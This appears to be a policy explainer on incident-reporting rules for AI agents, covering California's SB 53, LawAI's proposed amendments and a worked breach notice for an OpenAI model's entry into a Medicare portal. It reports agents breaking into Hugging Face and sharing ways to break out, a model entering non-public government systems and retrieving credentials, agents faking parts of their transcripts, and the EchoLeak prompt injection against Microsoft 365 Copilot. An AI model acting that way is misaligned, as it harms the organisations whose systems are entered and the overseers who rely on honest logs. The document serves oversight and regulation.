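Suppose the victim, the staff and an embedded assessor each have a 10% chance of exposing an incident, and journalists and outside researchers together have a 5% chance. The chance that the incident stays secret is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 69%, so the chance of exposure, *q*, is about 31%. If disclosure costs $20 million, the penalty needed to make concealment more expensive falls from $180 million, when only the victim might expose the incident, to about $45 million. Cutting the cost of disclosure to $5 million would lower the penalty by about the same amount, even if only the victim might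 expose the incident.

These percentages are invented, and real routes aren't independent. The victim, researchers and reporters would all notice a flood of junk packages, but they would all miss a three-minute login. If only staff and assessors could expose the login, each with a 10% chance, *q* would be 19% and the penalty would have to exceed about $85 million.

Whether a quiet incident comes to light therefore depends mostly on people over whom the developer has some power. The developer employs the staff, chooses the assessors and can redact what the assessors write. Agent identifiers would help because they would give the victim a realistic chance of discovering the agent's visit without anyone inside the company having to speak up.

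A developer can also lower *q* by restricting who sees its logs or by not searching them, because employees can't reveal incidents they don't know about. Both tactics are less effective if an assessor can choose which transcripts to read and the company can't redact what the assessor finds.

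## What should a reporting rule for AI agents require?

The most detailed plans for a reporting rule covering AI agents are for California, where state officials had concluded that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold in SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* on 18 September 2026, giving the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. Among other things, Newsom wanted the definition of a "critical safety incident" to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". LawAI, a legal research institute, responded to the order by proposing seven amendments to SB 53. Newsom released the agency's recommendations on 18 November.

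### What should trigger a report?

One option is to require reports only after harm occurs, as most of SB 53's categories do. This produces few reports, each about something plainly bad, which suits a regulator with a small staff. But the harm an agent does often depends on which systems it gets into. An agent that uses a password it finds to read employment tables does little damage. The same behaviour could lock nurses out of a hospital's drug records, and a regulator that learns of it only after the hospital incident has missed its chance to prevent the harm.

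A rule could instead let the developer judge whether an event was dangerous enough to report. SB 53 does this for deceptive models, with its test of "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI argues that no developer can make that judgement with confidence.

LawAI prefers observable events. Its first amendment would make developers report each of these when it occurs, whether or not it causes harm:

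- someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model, changes them or copies them out
- a model gets round its developer's controls
- a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously
- critical infrastructure suffers damage or disruption.

Developers would also have to report any case where a model materially contributed to death, serious injury or substantial property damage through one of the law's catastrophic risks or through automated AI research.

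Anyone with the logs can check whether most of these events happened, so a regulator could later show that a developer had failed to report one. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) already calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to its reporting portal. A list of events comes much closer to that standard than the current deception test.

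LawAI's wording may still miss quiet cases. OpenAI had allowed the model that entered the Medicare portal to use live websites, so the model may not have bypassed any of OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could also argue that a model searching for statistics had not carried out a "cyberattack". To avoid that argument, the rule could require developers to report whenever an agent, without permission, entered a non-public part of an outside system, changed or deleted something there, exposed its data or stopped it working.

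| Event | Serious harm | LawAI's list | Entry, change, exposure or disruption without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A model enters the Medicare portal | Probably not | Arguable | Yes |
| Agents write 18,000 posts on a disused wiki that anyone can edit | No | Only if they got round the developer's controls | Arguable, because the wiki was open to everyone |
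| The developer's own filter stops an agent at a login page | No | No | No |

Even plain wording leaves doubtful cases, such as the wiki or an agent that copies public pages against a website's terms of use. A regulator could settle these with published examples, and LawAI's proposal would let Cal OES add new categories by regulation, without waiting for the legislature. That power would be useful because a list drafted from the known cases on the day Newsom signed his order would have left out the Medicare breach, which became public six days later.

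There is no sign in the numbers so far that a broad trigger would bury serious reports under trivial ones, which is the usual objection to it. OpenAI had notified a little over 100 organisations by late September, and not all of those cases were break-ins. If ten developers each had 100 reportable cases a year, the regulator would receive 1,000 reports, compared with the 13,840 that the UK's data protection regulator received in the first year of the GDPR. The total could grow quickly as companies run more agents, so the regulator would still need a way to sort reports by urgency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to sort incident information among the choices that California still has to make.

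#### Near misses

A flood of reports is a more realistic worry with near misses. LawAI proposes that developers report near misses and any other incident they consider important for public safety, public health or national security. It argues that such a broad category is fair because it depends on what the developer believes. But it is unclear whether near misses must also be important in the developer's opinion. If so, a developer can leave out any near miss it considers unimportant, and if not, it may have to report every blocked login.

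A better rule would base the type of report on what stopped the agent. If the other organisation's defences stopped it, or it failed by luck, the developer's own safeguards had already failed, and the incident deserves its own report. If the developer's filter stopped the agent, a count would usually be enough. Those counts would fit in the quarterly risk reports that LawAI wants large developers to send the state. A developer might report that its filter had stopped 4,100 attempts to use other people's passwords in one quarter, up from 300 the quarter before, and the regulator could then ask what had changed.

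For the EU, LawAI favours covering near misses that indicate a material increase in the systemic risk from the model. That test has much the same weakness as the California wording that LawAI wants to replace.

#### Unreleased models

SB 53's reporting duty applies only to incidents involving models above its computing threshold. LawAI would require a developer covered by the law to report incidents involving any of its foundation models, including those it uses internally or is still training. LawAI expects developers to build models that fall below the threshold but are more capable than today's best. The change would also cover the kind of experimental model that entered the Medicare portal.

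A rule that covered only developers, as SB 53 does, would miss some of those who run dangerous agents, such as a firm that downloads a capable model and deploys it. An affected organisation needs to know just as urgently when the agent belongs to a small firm. A duty to notify affected organisations could apply to anyone who runs an agent, while only large developers would have to file detailed reports.

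For the EU, LawAI suggests covering purely internal models when they have a foreseeable and substantial impact there, for example because a model acted inside the EU. LawAI is unsure whether the AI Act allows this.

#### Many agents, one incident

Agents can cause an incident even when none of them misbehaves. Suppose a developer sets 1,000 agents to check the same labour agency's figures, and each requests ten pages a minute. A keen reader might request pages at that rate, but the agency's server receives 10,000 requests a minute and stops working. Pustozerova and colleagues describe security failures in which each component works as intended but their interaction causes the problem. A rule should therefore count the combined effect of a developer's agents. One report could cover the whole episode, provided it lists every affected organisation and each gets its own notice.

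Agents from different companies are harder to deal with, because each company sees only its own share of the traffic. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to record the chain of delegation, meaning which person or agent passed the task to which agent. If two companies reported the same chain, a regulator could combine their reports.

### Who tells the affected organisation?

None of LawAI's seven amendments would require a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent had entered. This is the largest gap in the current proposals. The November recommendations, as summarised in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), would widen reporting to government agencies. A state office in Sacramento could pass a warning on to an agency in Canberra, but the extra step would take time, during which a stolen password could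 still be used.

Under the GDPR, a company that processes data for another must tell that company about a breach, which is a usable precedent. A rule for agents could require whoever ran the agent to notify any organisation it harmed, even if the two had never dealt with each other. In a case like Google's, where an outside lab ran the test, the lab might have the logs and only the developer might be able to interpret them. The rule could make both responsible for notifying the harmed organisation until one of them shows that the notice arrived.

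A better reporting rule would require the developer to reach someone who responds to breaches and to get a reply from that person. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal waited in an inbox for tip-offs. Many websites publish a security contact in a standard file called security.txt, but the file is meant for people who report flaws, so it can lead to the same kind of inbox. If nobody replied within a day, the developer would telephone and also contact the country's cyber security agency. The same fallback would apply to a disused wiki with no active owner.

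Criminals would send fake notices too. An email announcing that an AI agent has broken in, with a link for more details, would make an effective scam. The national agency could help by confirming that a notice is genuine.

### How quickly?

California now gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and the November recommendations would cut this to 48 hours. If the same limits had applied to telling Services Australia, and OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the results would have been as follows.

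| Rule | Latest date for the notice | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | 83 |
| 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 69 |
| 48 hours from discovery | 14 August | 56 |
| 48 hours from discovery, with a duty to check records within 30 days | 21 July | 32 |

The shorter deadline would have saved 27 days, and a duty to check records promptly would have saved almost as many more. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain "reasonable incident detection procedures", so that they can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. "Reasonable" is vague, but a fixed 30-day limit could be too demanding for a small company and too lax for one with good monitoring. A regulator could set firmer limits for runs with live internet access, since only those are supposed to touch outside systems. It would still need some check on other runs, because the Hugging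 Face agents were never supposed to get online.

The main argument against fast reporting is that early reports are often wrong. A developer might name the wrong server or raise an alarm over something harmless, wasting the affected organisation's time. But waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy. OpenAI investigated the Medicare breach for four weeks, and its first notice was still wrong about credentials.

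Splitting the report into stages lets a developer be quick first and thorough later. The first notice would contain only what the other organisation needs to protect itself, and the developer would correct it as it investigated. For this to work, the form has to separate three answers that people easily confuse: "no", "we looked and found no evidence", and "we haven't looked yet". A security team that reads "no evidence of access to credentials" may leave its passwords alone, but it will probably change them if it reads "not yet checked".

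A rule with a short deadline also needs to require a follow-up report. Under SB 53, later reports are optional, and LawAI points out that nothing in the law lets Cal OES demand one. If legislators cut the deadline to 48 hours without requiring a follow-up, the state would learn of incidents sooner but might learn less about them, because developers would have 13 fewer days to investigate before reporting.

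### What should a report contain?

The affected organisation mainly needs to know when and how the agent got in, what it read or changed, which credentials it accessed, and whom to call. A regulator that wants to know why the incident happened needs much more information.

Public notices about a flaw in an AI agent don't always reveal its cause. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read a user's email, reveal private information. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, and public notices explained what could happen. Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from those notices whether the assistant had mistaken the hidden instructions for its user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Better filtering of incoming text might fix the first problem, but the second would require changes to the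 model. The assistant's logs and written reasoning could help show which happened, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its decision.

Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into what a developer should put in its report and what it should keep for investigators.

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant extracts with private details removed | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including its reasoning, with times and identifiers |
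| System details | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, and harmless settings needed to repeat the run | Training data and methods, safeguards, and a record of what changed between versions |
| Tools | What each tool was, its version, what it let the agent do and what access it required | Each request and response, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

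For serious incidents, they would also give investigators secure access to the same version of the model to repeat the run. A written record may show that an agent logged in with somebody else's password, but investigators would have to repeat the run to find out whether it would do so again, and how often.

Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts from universities and industry for a longer list. They designed it for agents that an attacker has compromised, but they note that the description of the agent could also be useful when the agent itself does the harm. Their most important additions are these:

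- Memory: everything the agent read from and wrote to its memory. In the labour agency example, the agent might have saved the old password weeks earlier, during a different task.
- Autonomy: how much freedom the developer meant the agent to have, and how much it actually had. A person may have been supposed to approve each login but clicked "yes" without reading.
- Tools: which tools the agent could have used, as well as those it did use.
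- Identity: whose permissions the agent was using at each step.
- Other agents: how the developer meant them to work together, which ones took part, and every message they exchanged.

Messages between agents would have mattered most in the Hugging Face case, where the agents shared ways to break out. A report based on only one agent's log would have left out most of what happened.

A rule should not require all of this in every report. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be compulsory, and they worry that too much paperwork could itself cause failures. A sensible rule would require the short items in every report and require developers to keep the long ones in case an investigator wants them.

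#### Reports that leak

A detailed report can cause harm if the wrong person reads it. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company solely to make it file a report, hoping the report will reveal the company's secrets. Publishing only totals reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose a regulator announces that five developers reported stolen credentials last quarter. A rival that had filed four of those reports under false names would know only one was real, and might guess whose it was from other public information. If developers use AI agents to write their reports, an attacker could also trick those agents into including private information.

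The list of evidence from Pustozerova and colleagues includes the authentication tokens that an agent used. These are digital keys that may still work, so a report should not print them, but should identify each one well enough for its owner to cancel it.

One proposal for protecting privacy is to replace free text with broad categories, each large enough to hold many reports. This would work for published statistics. But with only a few large developers, many categories would hold one or two cases, and the regulator couldn't tell from ticked boxes why an agent went looking for passwords. The regulator therefore also needs a confidential account in ordinary prose.

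Using separate documents also addresses much of the objection about trade secrets. The affected organisation doesn't need to know how the developer trained its model, and the regulator doesn't need to publish that information. Some risk remains, because each extra copy of a secret gives thieves another chance to steal it, and a regulator holding detailed reports from every leading developer would be an attractive target.

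### Keeping the evidence

LawAI would make developers preserve the evidence of an incident for five years, but this protects the evidence only after somebody has noticed the incident. OpenAI apparently took weeks to find the Medicare breach and at least three months to find the one involving bushfire data. If it had deleted its records after 30 days, it would probably have missed both.

Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. They suggest a default period that a developer extends when an investigation needs it, with longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that can use people's bank accounts. Some approved business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, and Ezell and colleagues would limit who can get these.

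The EU AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. That would have been long enough for both Australian cases, but Pustozerova and colleagues fear six months may be too short when an attacker alters an agent's memory a little at a time. They also want records that nobody, including the agent, can secretly change. METR found that some of the Hugging Face agents had faked parts of their transcripts.

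At $20 per terabyte a month, storing the roughly 50 petabytes in OpenAI's review would cost about $1 million a month, about what OpenAI says it spends on two days of searching them, so storage is probably not the main cost. Privacy is a stronger objection, because logs can contain customers' conversations and documents. Records of a developer's own training and testing should contain less of this material, although the 53 leaked ChatGPT images suggest that they contain some. Long retention would be easiest to justify for those internal runs, which produced most of the known incidents.

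### Who can investigate?

A regulator needs the power to demand evidence. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings. METR had none of these powers at OpenAI and had to negotiate over what it could examine and quote.

Such powers would also fix a weakness in the reports California already receives. Large developers regularly send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But the summaries cover only the assessments developers choose to carry out, so a developer can report less by assessing fewer risks. LawAI's proposal would require developers to cover each category of catastrophic risk in quarterly reports, and to tell the state within 24 hours if a risk rose well above the level they last reported.

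The November recommendations rely more on independent auditors. California would license them, require testing throughout training and deployment, and consider having officials assign auditors to companies. METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies will keep working with them. State assignment would relieve some of that pressure, but it can't start soon because Newsom's order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving auditors.

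### Warning others about the same fault

LawAI proposes letting California share incident reports with other states that keep them equally confidential, and alerting other developers exposed to the same fault. The alerts should also go to organisations whose systems agents might enter. If a flaw in the Medicare portal came from a common software package, other agencies using it would have needed a warning more urgently than rival AI companies did.

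Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories set no deadlines, so a company could keep its promise even if its alert arrived after the same fault had affected everyone else.

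### Where the proposals stand

California's recommendations are not yet law. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December. Newsom leaves office soon, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". The shutdown authority, which has had most of the attention, would let the state order a company to turn off a model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That power depends on the reporting rule, because officials can hardly use it without first hearing about the emergency.

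| Proposal | What would change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order N-9-26 | Sought a wider definition of a critical safety incident | In force since 18 September, but changed no reporting duty itself |
| California's November recommendations | More kinds of reportable incident, a 48-hour deadline, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | Need legislation |
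| LawAI's amendments to SB 53 | Event-based triggers, all of a covered developer's models, near misses, investigations, five years of evidence and alerts to other developers | An outside proposal |
| LawAI's suggestions for the EU | Clearer definitions that cover attacks by models, and reporting of some near misses | An outside proposal; the AI Office could adopt the definitions in new guidelines |
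| Paris Call | Shared alerts about serious incidents | Signed on 9 November, with no deadlines |

Australia's government was also planning tighter rules after the Medicare breach, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Until the law changes, California's current definition determines which incidents are reported to state officials. Cal OES must send the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report may omit the best-known incident of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in, because the office considered it below the threshold.

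Developers could end up filing different reports in different places, and a national rule would help prevent that. Under the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, SB 53 already lets Cal OES recognise a federal reporting standard, even if the reports never go to the state, but only if the standard is at least substantially equivalent to California's.

### A worked example: the Medicare portal

OpenAI could have sent the first notice below by 14 August under a 48-hour rule. This assumes that its security team had already read the basic log of the visit when it documented the breach by 12 August. How much the team knew then is not public.

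| First notice | Entry |
|---|---|
| To | The breach-response team at Services Australia, with a copy to the Australian Signals Directorate |
| From | OpenAI's security team. Named contact and telephone number: unknown |
| What happened | An AI model run by OpenAI entered non-public parts of your Medicare statistics website without permission. This is a breach, and we are not writing as outside researchers to report a flaw |
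| When | 19 June 2026, at around 4 to 5 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time (about 18:00 to 19:00 UTC on 18 June). Time the visit ended: unknown |
| How it got in | Through a weakness in the website. Technical details: unknown |
| What it read | Internal files. List of files: unknown |
| What it changed | It wrote files to your server. Names and locations: unknown |
| Credentials | Not yet checked. Please treat any stored on the server as exposed |
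| Medical records | Not yet checked |
| What to do now | Save your logs from June, change the credentials, and look for the files the model left |
| Next update | Within seven days |

Some of the unknowns are missing only from the public record. OpenAI would have had its own telephone number and could probably have listed the files. The two entries marked "not yet checked" are different, because from them Services Australia would know to protect itself before anyone has the answer. Giving the time in UTC would also have prevented the later confusion over whether the delay was 83 or 84 days.

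A later report to a regulator would explain the causes as well. This version uses what had become public by early December.

| Later report | Known | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Experimental, not intended for release, and without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products | Its name, version, settings and the computing power used to train it |
| Task | Find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria | The exact instructions, and whether other agents helped |
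| Events before the breach | The model had trouble finding published figures, and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | What it wrote in its reasoning when it moved on to Services Australia |
| Tools and freedom | It could use live websites | Which tools it had, and whether anything was supposed to limit it to public pages |
| Data | It retrieved internal files and credentials; OpenAI found no evidence that it reached medical records | Whose credentials they were, whether they still worked, and whether any agent used them |
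| Changes | It wrote files to the server | What the files did, and whether anyone has removed them |
| Memory | Nothing public | Whether the model saved anything that later runs could use |
| Discovery | OpenAI found the breach by 12 August, in a review prompted by the Hugging Face incident | Whether any alarm went off in June |
| Correction | OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence of access to credentials; its later statement listed them among the things retrieved | When OpenAI found the mistake, and when it told Services Australia |
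| Prevention | OpenAI blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, and says its current monitoring would have caught the activity | Whether anyone outside OpenAI has tested the monitoring |
| Others at risk | OpenAI's agents also reached other Australian government sites | Whether any of them had the same weakness |

Services Australia could supply a few of the missing details itself, such as whether the files are still on its server and whether the credentials worked. Almost all the rest depend on OpenAI's records. An investigator with the powers that LawAI proposes would probably start with the model's reasoning when it left the health institute's website, because that could show whether the model knew it was trying to get into places without permission.
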